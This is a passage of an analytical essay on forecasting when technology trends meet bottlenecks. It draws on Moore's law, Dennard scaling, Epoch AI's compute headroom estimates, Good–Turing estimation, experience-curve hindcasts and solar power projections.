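If research effort stops growing, how sharply progress slows depends on how fast research productivity is falling. In the period Bloom and colleagues studied, productivity halved about once every five doublings of transistor density. If the industry had then frozen its research effort and that relationship had held, progress would have slowed mildly at first. The doubling time would have lengthened gradually from two years to four over the next five doublings, which would have taken about 14 years instead of ten.

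Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews evidence from varied fields that, as with Moore's law, each improvement takes more research than the last. So an unbroken trend in technology will often depend on a growing input, and anyone who cites the trend should know what that input is and how long it can keep growing.

The figure of 18 doesn't explain why research became less productive. *Below the Surface* (2026) points to two causes in chipmaking. Production equipment became exponentially more expensive as components shrank, and the components are now approaching the size of atoms. Both causes operate at once and are hard to separate. The difference matters for a forecast because more money can offset rising costs for a long time but can't make atoms smaller. Soft Machines' *Eroom’s law strikes again* argues that the research effort behind Moore's law was unsustainable and that this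 must account for much of the recent slowdown in computing power. The increase in effort alone doesn't show that it was unsustainable, because an industry with fast-growing sales may be able to afford it.

### Processor clock speed

A trend can also continue after the technologies behind it reach their limits, if a new technology takes over each time. The history of the microprocessor includes one such transition that succeeded and one that failed. A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs per second, and for decades it rose as transistors shrank. A set of rules called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, explains why.

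In each generation, engineers made transistors about 30% shorter and narrower, so twice as many fitted into the same area. If they also reduced the voltage by 30%, switching a transistor took only about a third of the energy, so the chip could make 2.8 times as many switches per second on the same power. Doubling the number of transistors and having each switch 1.4 times as often produced that 2.8-fold increase, so chips became faster without becoming hotter.

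Two limits ended this. According to Shape of Code's *dennard scaling a necessary condition for moores law* (2026), engineers struggled to get the voltage below one volt, and the insulating layer in a transistor's gate leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. As a result, according to Gustavus' *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, the number of switches per unit of energy only doubled in each generation. Doubling the number of transistors used up all of that gain, so clock speed had to stay the same. Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) dates the plateau to around 2005, and Shape of Code dates it to 2007.

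Transistors kept shrinking because manufacturers redesigned the gate in 2007 with a different insulator, such as hafnium oxide. Shape of Code finds that the shrinking didn't slow until about 2014. In the mid-2000s, someone following clock speed would have announced the end of a decades-old trend, but transistor counts would have looked normal.

The change was partly hidden from users because manufacturers used the extra transistors to add processor cores. Doubling the cores doubles a chip's peak output if a program can keep them all busy. Otherwise, Amdahl's law limits the gain. A program that can divide 95% of its work among cores runs 1.9 times as fast on two cores as on one, and can never run more than 20 times as fast, however many cores are added. This limit replaced the earlier one, and how soon users reached it depended on the program.

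A long record is also less reassuring when the trend depends on handovers from one technology to the next. Suppose three technologies in succession have carried a trend through twenty doublings. Laplace's rule gives a 95% chance that the next doubling will be on trend. But if the present technology is close to its limit, the next doubling needs another handover. There have been only two successful handovers so far, so the same rule gives a 75% chance that the next one will succeed.

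### Why some bottlenecks never show

Amdahl was arguing against people who had claimed for over a decade that single computers had reached their limits. He replied partly by pointing out that designers had overcome one obstacle after another, although it was always difficult to foresee how they would deal with the next, because "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." Amdahl, who gave us the best-known formula for bottlenecks, was thus also optimistic about trends, and he was right for almost forty years, while clock speed kept rising.

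Obstacles tend to be overcome because the reward for improving a slow step grows as the rest of the process gets faster. In the 20-hour job, doubling the speed of the one-hour step would at first raise overall speed by under 3%, and hardly anyone would bother. Once the other work is a hundred times as fast, doubling the speed of that step raises overall speed by 72%. Engineers and investors then have a strong motive to work on a problem they had sensibly ignored.

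Gorban, Pokidysheva and colleagues (2009), in *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes*, prove a version of this for living things. In their model, an organism has a fixed amount of a resource for reducing several harmful pressures, and its fitness depends only on the worst one. Suppose the pressures are 10, 7 and 4, and the organism has five units of the resource, each of which reduces one pressure by one. The best plan is to use three units to bring the 10 down to 7, then one on each of the two 7s, which leaves 6, 6 and 4. *Correlations, Risk and Crisis* (2009) compares this strategy to a cooper repairing a barrel by starting with the shortest stave.

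A system that obeys the law of the minimum will seem to violate it once it has adapted well, because no single factor stands out as the limit. This helps explain why a trend can continue through a series of bottlenecks without a visible pause. It should also worry anyone who relies on the trend, because a well-adapted system may be close to several limits at once. Relieving only one of the two pressures of 6 would not help the organism. Its resource was also finite, and an observer who saw only the organism's fitness couldn't tell how much of that resource was left. Adaptation may similarly have required the growing research effort behind Moore's law.

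Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. If they are right, most growth came from automating one bottleneck after another. But the estimate is fragile. They call their figures preliminary, and they measured the history of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people in annual productivity growth drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and almost none of the 87% remains.

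### When a bottleneck will show

A large reward for removing a bottleneck isn't always enough to remove it. Chipmakers had a strong incentive to get clock speed rising again after the mid-2000s, but they could not lower the voltage much further. They did reduce the current leaking through the transistor gate, because a better insulating material existed. Whether a bottleneck shows therefore depends first on whether anyone can expand or replace the scarce input, and only then on how much they can pay to do so.

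Whether a bottleneck is visible also depends on what is measured. Clock speed depends on a few physical properties of one device, so there were few ways to keep raising it once it hit a bottleneck. Total computing power is a broader measure that can also grow through more cores, more chips and better designs, so it is more likely to stay on trend when one component stalls. A stalled component is therefore not enough to show that the broad trend will end. Steady growth in the broad measure can also hide stalled components, since new ones may be replacing them.

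The speed of growth also matters, because the solution has to arrive in time. Suppose a new factory takes four years to build. If sales double every ten years, the owner can wait until the old factory is about three quarters full and still open the new one before running out of capacity. If sales double every year, construction has to start when the old factory is one sixteenth full, so the owner would have to spend the money based on a forecast that the trend will continue.

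## Estimating bottlenecks before they bind, including those nobody has listed

A factory owner who must start building years before she needs the space can't wait for sales to slow before looking for limits on growth. She can estimate those limits by checking how much of each input is left. That covers only the inputs she has thought of, so she also has to leave some probability that another input will run short.

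### Headroom accounting

The estimate takes four steps:

1. List the inputs and steps that growth depends on.
2. Measure how fast growth is using up each one.
3. Convert what is left into doublings of headroom.
4. Judge the chance that somebody finds a workaround before the input binds.

If the supply of an input is fixed, the third step is

headroom in doublings = log₂(supply ÷ present use)

The bakery that sells 100 loaves a day can double its sales 3.3 times before it fills its oven and 3.6 times before it fills its van, so the oven will bind first.

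Supply usually grows too, and then the time left depends on how much faster use is growing:

years left = log(supply ÷ use) ÷ log(growth of use ÷ growth of supply)

Both growth figures in the formula are multiples per year. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power. Their use quadruples every year while the world total triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. By the formula, they would be using all of it after 5.6 years, or after 14 months if the world supply were fixed. The result is very sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. If the world total grew 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the 5.6 years would become twelve.

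The fourth step is the least mechanical, since it means judging whether anyone can expand or replace the input in time.

### Epoch AI's list of 2024

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* is a detailed example of the method. It concerns training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute had been growing fourfold a year, or two doublings, and the largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10^25 operations. Six more years at that pace would add twelve doublings and bring them to 2 × 10^29. Epoch AI asked whether four inputs would allow this by 2030. One of them, latency, is the time taken by calculations and signals that have to happen one after another, which limits how much training fits into a few months.

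| Input | Largest training run it would allow in 2030 | Doublings above the largest runs of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 9 to 15 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 11 to 17 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 10 to 22 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 16 to 21 |

Epoch AI concluded that twelve doublings were probably feasible, and that power was likely to bind first and chips second. But three of the four ranges in the same table have lower ends below twelve, so any of those three constraints could end the trend early.

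The second step took the most work, because twelve doublings of compute don't require twelve doublings of power. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. An on-trend run in 2030 would use about 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Without these adjustments, multiplying 27 megawatts by 5,000 gives 135 gigawatts, several times what all US data centres were using, and someone might have concluded that the trend couldn't continue.

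Each of those savings also has a limit. Epoch AI has since estimated that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that the largest runs would reach that length around 2027. Longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If that means a third of the doublings, growth would drop from fourfold a year to about 2.5-fold once runs stopped getting longer, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

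Epoch AI considered two ways around the limits on power. Developers could spread a training run over several sites, which raised the available power from 1–5 gigawatts to 2–45 gigawatts. They could also pay for new power stations. A gas plant takes less than two years to build, and power infrastructure would cost only about 40% as much as the chips it served. Delays would be a bigger difficulty than money, because transmission lines took about ten years and new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

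### The same limits in 2026

Power supply has kept up well so far. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, not counting cooling. That site reached the bottom of Epoch AI's range for a single campus in 2030 four years early. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace it would pass 5,000 megawatts in late 2028. The largest planned site on the list would have only 2,263 megawatts by then. This gap doesn't necessarily mean a slowdown, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, and the biggest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

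Construction times have also slowed compute scaling less than some expected. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave Meta's Hyperion data centre as an example of a project that would take four or five years and finish in late 2029 or 2030. The November 2026 list gives 2028 as Hyperion's completion date.

The forecast for chips also looks accurate. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30% to 100% a year and each chip to become 44% faster a year, which together would increase computing power 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that newly added computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

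Epoch AI assumed that the best-equipped developer could devote about 26% of the world's AI chips to a single training run, which was too generous, at least for the first years. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power for everything it did, including serving customers. That removes at least one doubling of headroom. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers paused the growth of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, partly because a run of 10^27 operations would have tied up at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips, and partly because they had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into better models.

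The largest known training run used only about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, though companies disclose little about their recent models. That is almost nine doublings short of 2 × 10^29. Training runs so far have hardly tested the limits set by data and latency, since the largest known run is seven doublings below the lowest estimate for data and more than twelve below the lowest for latency.

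Progress has needed less training compute than the 2024 trend implied. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations. The largest may have used more. Two years of fourfold annual growth from 5 × 10^25 would have given 8 × 10^26. The headroom estimates for chips and power could therefore be roughly right but a poor guide to how fast AI would improve, because developers found ways to improve it that used less of the training compute Epoch AI was counting.

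The 2024 study deliberately left out whether companies would pay for all this, but money now belongs on the list of possible bottlenecks. Spending on AI data centres and chips is approaching $1 trillion a year, and five large technology companies were on course, by the end of 2026, to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in. Epoch AI thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But if the leading labs absorb most of the world's AI computing power, they can keep quadrupling their use only if total spending more than doubles every year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would mean $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

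### Early signs

Headroom estimates go out of date, so it helps to know the signs that an input is about to bind or has just started to.

The price of an input often rises as it becomes scarce. Revenue from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high. In 2024 Epoch AI had named high-bandwidth memory, a type that manufacturers package together with AI chips, as one of the two constraints on chip production. Manufacturers were already making more of it by diverting capacity from DRAM, so part of the shortage affected people who had nothing to do with AI.

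High prices also fund new factories. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) sees a risk that today's shortage will lead to overcapacity. So a price rise is good evidence that an input is scarce now, but much weaker evidence that it will still be scarce in five years.

Queues matter most where paying more doesn't shorten the wait, as with the five-year wait for a grid connection. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reports from industry sources that memory manufacturers had allocated much of their 2027 output by August 2026. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) quotes the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, who expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and supply to catch up no earlier than late 2028. Team Group sells memory and gains if customers order early, which is a reason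 to discount the forecast somewhat. Limits on how much customers may use an AI model are also a kind of queue, and developers have taken them as a sign of scarce computing power, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

Another sign of an approaching bottleneck is that each extra unit of effort achieves less. A small test can reveal this by pushing one part of the process much harder than normal. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) calculates what such a test would find for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that answers many users at once. To give each of B users 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the rack needs 1.5 × B milliseconds for computing and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds for moving data in and out of memory. The two happen in parallel, so the slower one determines the total time.

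| Users at once | Tokens per second | Gain from the last doubling of users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | |
| 200 | 206,000 | 90% |
| 400 | 374,000 | 81% |
| 800 | 630,000 | 68% |
| 1,600 | 667,000 | 6% |
| 3,200 | 667,000 | 0% |

Memory is the bottleneck up to about 870 users, then computing speed. The falling gains give some warning, although most of the drop comes within a single doubling. An operator could run this test on one rack before buying a thousand. Measuring is also safer than calculating from specifications. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real tests, the chips reached about 65% of their rated computing speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed, so the specifications had understated the memory constraint.

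However, a small test can reveal only the bottlenecks that exist at a small scale. For example, overloading a single server rack doesn't show how long a data center would wait for a grid connection.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the accounting is complete, there are no early signs of a bottleneck, and a further search finds no others. The philosophers Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger studied a similar situation in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014). Physicists may trust a theory they can't yet test because nobody has found another that does the same job, despite years of trying. Dawid and colleagues asked whether this failure to find a rival is evidence for the theory.

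The difficulty is that the theory itself makes no prediction about whether physicists will find rivals to it. Dawid and colleagues therefore connect the two through a third quantity, the number of rivals that could exist. If there are few, a long search is more likely to come up empty. If there are few, it is also more likely that the theory in hand is the right one, since scientists have no perfect method for picking the right theory among several that fit the data. ("Right" here means consistent with all observations, past and future.) They prove that the failed search raises the theory's probability under five assumptions:

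- Once the number of rivals is known, the failed search carries no further information about whether the theory is right.
- The difficulty of finding rivals is independent of how many exist.
- Having more rivals never makes a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
- Having more rivals never makes the theory more likely to be right.
- The number of rivals is truly uncertain, and it makes some difference both to the search and to the theory's chances.

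The proof covers even the possibility of infinitely many rivals, as long as one isn't certain of it.

For a trend, the theory is the forecast that growth will last, and its rivals are the bottlenecks missing from the list. Suppose a team sees a 50% chance that an unlisted bottleneck would bind within six doublings. They give the trend a 90% chance of lasting that long if there is no such bottleneck, and 40% if there is one, because somebody may find a way round it. Their forecast before searching is therefore 65%. They also see a 50% chance that such bottlenecks are hard to find. They would miss an easy one 20% of the time and a hard one 90% of the time.

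After the search finds nothing, the probability of an unlisted bottleneck falls from 50% to 35%, and the probability that the trend lasts rises from 65% to 72%. But the probability that bottlenecks are hard to find also rises, from 50% to 61%. Dawid and colleagues warn that a failed search for alternatives to a theory can be stronger evidence that the problem is too hard for the searchers than it is for the theory.

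The second assumption looks doubtful for bottlenecks, because a complicated supply chain probably has more of them and each is probably harder to spot. Suppose the team thinks its process is equally likely to be complicated or simple. It gives an unlisted bottleneck a probability of 80% in a complicated process, where its search misses nine in ten, and 20% in a simple one, where it misses one in five. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of a bottleneck only from 50% to 43%. The chance that a real search would have missed something therefore matters as much as the fact that it found nothing, as with the search that the evaluation group METR made for bottlenecks in AI research at Anthropic.

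Dawid and colleagues concede that scientists will disagree about these probabilities, and suggest checking the field's record. If similar theories in the same field that also had no known rivals have usually passed their later tests, a new one deserves more trust. Forecasters could likewise check how often trends continued after earlier searches for bottlenecks had found none.

### Unconceived alternatives and the catch-all

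The philosopher Kyle Stanford drew the opposite lesson from the history of science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported just as well, and that later scientists accepted. One of his examples is Darwin, who explained heredity by supposing that every part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive organs. It did not occur to Darwin that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. Stanford reasoned that if able people have so often missed serious alternatives, scientists today are probably missing some too.

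Forecasters seem to have the same problem. Even a careful search in 1960 for shortages that could slow world population growth would have missed the change in how many children people wanted.

Stanford and Dawid's group disagree more about which record to consult than about logic. Stanford's examples come from theories that were later replaced, and looking only at those exaggerates how often theories are replaced, just as a collection of failed forecasts exaggerates how often forecasts fail. A fair count would also include the searches that had found everything important. Nobody seems to have made such a count for bottlenecks.

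A forecaster can assign some probability to a catch-all, the hypothesis that something nobody has thought of yet will stop the trend. Without it, the probabilities on her list add up to 100%, which implies that the list is complete. Suppose she assigns 30% to power stopping a trend by 2030, 20% to chips, 10% to the catch-all and 40% to nothing stopping it. If power then turns out to be plentiful, she must spread its 30% over the rest in proportion. Chips rise to 29%, the catch-all to 14% and "nothing" to 57%. Ruling out a listed bottleneck makes the trend more likely to continue, but it also makes an unlisted bottleneck more likely.

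Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, which is hard to estimate when the cause is unknown. This is easier for a trend than for a scientific theory, because an unlisted bottleneck must be consistent with all the growth so far. The forecaster can also describe it by a hazard per doubling (the chance that it binds during a doubling, given that it hasn't already) without knowing what it is.

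### The Good–Turing estimate

Statisticians have a formula for the chance that the next thing they see will be of a kind they have never seen. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had broken codes during the war. The formula is

chance that the next item is of a new kind = kinds seen exactly once ÷ items seen

If a naturalist has caught 200 butterflies and ten species appear only once among them, she should estimate the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species at about 10 in 200, or 5%. The estimate uses the species caught only once because a collection with many of them has probably missed many others.

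A forecaster could apply this method to slowdowns. If 20 past slowdowns had eight known kinds of cause, and five of those kinds appeared only once, the chance that the next slowdown has a new kind of cause would be 5 in 20, or 25%.

This is only a rough guide. The formula assumes that each item is an independent draw from an unchanging population, whereas technology and the economy keep changing. The result also depends on how finely the forecaster sorts the causes. If memory, packaging and power lines all count as "supply", almost nothing is new, and if every case gets its own label, the formula gives 100%. The 25% is the chance that a slowdown, if one happens, will have an unfamiliar cause. It doesn't indicate how soon a slowdown will come.

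### A combined estimate

Listed and unlisted bottlenecks can go into one forecast. Suppose that unlisted causes have a 5% chance of ending a trend at each doubling. One known input will bind after four doublings, and the chance of a workaround is even. The chance of six more doublings is

0.95^6 × 0.5 = 0.37

| Further doublings | Chance that the trend lasts that long |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
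| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 8 | 33% |

The forecast drops sharply after the fourth doubling, which a forecast based only on past growth could not have shown. If the first four doublings happen without a slowdown, the chance of completing all six rises from 37% to 45%. The growth record can't raise it further, because those four doublings don't test the workaround.

The two inputs to the sum are guesses, so it is worth trying others:

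| Unlisted hazard per doubling | Workaround 25% likely | Workaround 50% likely | Workaround 75% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 44% | 66% |
| 5% | 18% | 37% | 55% |
| 10% | 13% | 27% | 40% |

The chance of a workaround usually matters more than the hazard from unlisted bottlenecks over six doublings, but the hazard would matter more over twenty. Even if the workaround were certain, a 10% hazard per doubling would leave the trend only a 12% chance of lasting twenty doublings.

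The growth record alone can't justify a hazard as low as 5% per doubling. After ten doublings without a slowdown, Laplace's rule gives a 65% chance of six more, compared with 74% under a steady 5% hazard. Using the 65% would lower the combined estimate from 37% to 32%.

Multiplying the two parts is also valid only if they are independent. A financial crisis, for example, might both end the trend directly and stop anyone from paying for the workaround. Independence matters for listed inputs too. If two inputs each have a 50% chance of being sufficient, the chance that both are sufficient is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always go together. Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 model that growth in power supply and growth in chip production were moderately linked, because it expected that investors who pay for one will tend to pay for the other.

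### "Some unknown bottleneck will appear"

Optimists often complain that a catch-all for unlisted bottlenecks can excuse any forecast. A sceptic predicts that an unknown bottleneck will stop a trend, the trend continues, and the sceptic replies that the bottleneck hasn't appeared yet. No amount of further growth could prove this wrong. The complaint is fair against anyone who leaves the claim that open-ended, just as "nothing grows for ever" is no help in predicting next year's growth.

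The remedy is to attach a probability and a date. If someone estimates a 50% chance that an unlisted bottleneck will slow growth during each doubling, continued growth is evidence against that estimate. After six doublings without a slowdown, the odds have shifted by a factor of 47 towards a rival estimate of 5%. The 5% estimate can also be corrected, but more slowly. A forecast is even easier to check if it names a mechanism, as the essay *Slowdown After 2028* does. It calculates that the raw computing power of the largest training systems rose about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, and predicts that the growth of training compute will slow after 2028. By 2030 or so it should be clear whether that prediction was right.

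Sceptics can reply that "somebody will find a way round it" is just as hard to refute as "something will get in the way". But unlisted workarounds do turn up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score on its capabilities index sped up by about 90% in April 2024. This was roughly when reasoning models arrived, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A list of bottlenecks drawn up in early 2024 would not have included that development. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from September 2025, considers departures from trend in both directions. The main reasons it gives include investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy, but also the automation of AI research, which could speed growth up.

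A forecaster who reserves some probability for unknown obstacles should also reserve some for unknown solutions. If this raises the chance of a workaround in the combined estimate from 50% to 65%, the chance of six doublings rises from 37% to 48%. The two allowances needn't be equal, because a shortage of one input can stop a whole process, while an improvement helps only if it eases that shortage or lets people do without the input. For example, a more efficient way of training models doesn't shorten the wait for a grid connection, but it may reduce how much power a developer needs.

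## What past trends did: continued, bent, or were called too early

A forecaster who reserves some probability for unknown obstacles and unknown solutions can check those guesses against earlier trends. Simple extrapolation has tended to work well over short periods, roughly as far ahead as the data reach back. Over longer periods, the errors become large and go in both directions. Many people have announced the end of a trend too early. Knowing what would eventually limit a trend helped forecasters in some cases and misled them in others.

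### The costs of 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, covering 10 to 39 years each. They tested several forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule only to data from before some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

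One rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, based on Theodore Wright's 1930s work on aircraft costs, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because production of most of these technologies had grown roughly exponentially, so a steady fall per doubling was also a steady fall per year. A rule that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

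Forecast errors grew the further ahead the forecasts were made. On average, the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected their forecast for electricity from household solar panels to be off by a factor of about two in 2020 and about five in 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each forecast, they took the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years and extended it from the latest cost. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead. If the random shocks to cost in different years are independent, then

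variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ in the bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope, which throws the forecast off in proportion to τ. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that, most of the forecast error comes from misestimating the slope.

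In the real data, squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because a good year for costs tends to follow another good year. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and chose its value to fit the errors. The formula then matched the growth of the errors over all twenty years. The table applies this version to solar modules, using their estimates: costs falling by about 10% a year, yearly shocks of 15%, and 33 yearly changes.

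| Years ahead | Central forecast, as a share of the starting cost | Typical error | Chance that cost is above its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Factor of 1.2 | 26% |
| 5 | 61% | Factor of 1.6 | 14% |
| 10 | 37% | Factor of 2.1 | 8% |
| 20 | 14% | Factor of 3.2 | 4% |

Forecasts further ahead are less accurate about the level but more accurate about the direction. For a plastic with yearly shocks of 7% and fifteen yearly changes on record, the typical error in the level would be about 7% after one year, 27% after five years and a factor of 1.9 after twenty. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so the fastest trends were the hardest to forecast precisely.

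Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

Their sample probably makes extrapolation look better than it is. They kept only technologies they judged to be improving, based on complete records that nobody could have seen at the time of the forecast. This excluded nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Of the 53 remaining technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of those data series come from a book published in 1972, a year before the oil crisis made the chemical industry's main raw material far more expensive.

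### Tests on later data

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) repeated the comparison and found that Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's law. The errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size, so a forecaster gains little evidence from finding that they agree.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the data for 2014 to 2018 fell within their prediction intervals. This was a fairly easy test, since they were forecasting only four years from 44 years of data.

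Extrapolation has also done better than experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks past expert cost forecasts for six energy technologies, and the two laws' forecasts for the same technologies, against actual costs in 2019. The laws' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges included the actual cost more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. Pooling many technologies gives a forecast little protection against a change that speeds them all up together.

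Solar modules cost 82 cents a watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a central forecast of 27 cents for 2024, with a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.28. Modules sold for roughly 10 cents in 2024, which is inside the range, but the range is wide enough to include a price rise of more than 50%.

### Choosing among 29 curves

Costs can fall for a long time without an obvious floor, but the spread of a product has a ceiling, so a forecaster also has to choose a type of sigmoid. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, found 29 models in the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the turning point comes. When they tried to work out which model had produced simulated data, the right class was easier to identify than the best model. Combining the forecasts of several plausible models tended to do better than using any one of them.

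Meade, in *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications*, adds that the model that fits past data best does not necessarily forecast best. *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995) fitted 17 models to twenty years of data on telephone ownership in 15 countries, then tested them on the following ten or eleven years. Simple curves such as the logistic significantly outperformed several with more parameters.

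Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, has a much larger sample. Wagenvoort and colleagues gathered 1,362 records of growth, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones, and kept 120 that had run almost their full course. After rescaling, the 120 curves had remarkably similar shapes. The damping function that described them best was close to

H = 1 − (y/L)^(2/3)

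where y is the present level and L is the ceiling. With this function, growth slows earlier than on a logistic curve. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is already 22% below its initial value, compared with 10% for the logistic.

If most technologies slow in this way, an unbroken trend is better evidence than the logistic curve implies. In the earlier example of five measurements exactly on trend, the odds against a ceiling at ten times the present level were 1.07 to 1 with the logistic curve. They are about 2.2 to 1 with this damping function. These odds are still modest, and they again depend on the assumption that the analyst knows the initial growth rate.

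Wagenvoort and colleagues then tested forecasts made when each technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level. The errors were typically within a factor of two, even for the distant future. This seems to conflict with the finding that early data reveal little about the ceiling. Part of the explanation is that the method also uses growth rates and noise levels typical of other technologies. In simulations without this information, fits made at the 5% stage put the ceiling at a median of only 40% of its true value, even with the right type of curve. The sample also lowers the errors, because it includes only technologies that reached at least 80% of their ceiling along a recognisable S-curve and leaves out those that failed early. A forecaster doesn't know which group a young technology will join.

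### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) underestimated solar power for many years. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, each edition of the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* raised the starting point to match the latest data, then projected that the solar capacity installed per year would stay about the same.

The IEA's 2015 outlook projected that installations of all renewables together would level off at 144 gigawatts a year until 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). The 2018 edition projected that annual solar installations would fall to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed more than 600 gigawatts of solar in 2025, bringing the total to about 2,800 gigawatts, according to PV Tech's *Global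 solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

In the IEA's defense, these were scenarios that projected what would follow from particular policies, without assigning probabilities. But its central scenario was wrong in the same direction year after year, which should have cast doubt on its assumptions. The outlooks did better on total energy demand. A study of all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine, found those projections largely accurate.

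It was well known what might eventually limit solar power. Panels produce nothing at night, so a grid that depends on them needs storage or other sources. But this didn't show at what level the limit would bind, and it turned out to be well above the 2015 level. Information about what was driving growth would have been more useful. The German-led Energy Watch Group pointed out that in 2015 the industry had already reached the investment costs the IEA had assumed for 2025 to 2040.

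People who extrapolated solar growth also made the opposite mistake and predicted too much. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, while total energy use grew by 2.6%. If both trends continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They presented this as a rough calculation with no error estimate, and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. On that path, solar's share would have been about 8% in 2024. By Wagenvoort's figures, it was between 2% and 3% of useful energy, a slightly different measure. The same paper's method predicted too slow a fall in the price of solar modules, while its extrapolation overestimated how much energy they would produce.

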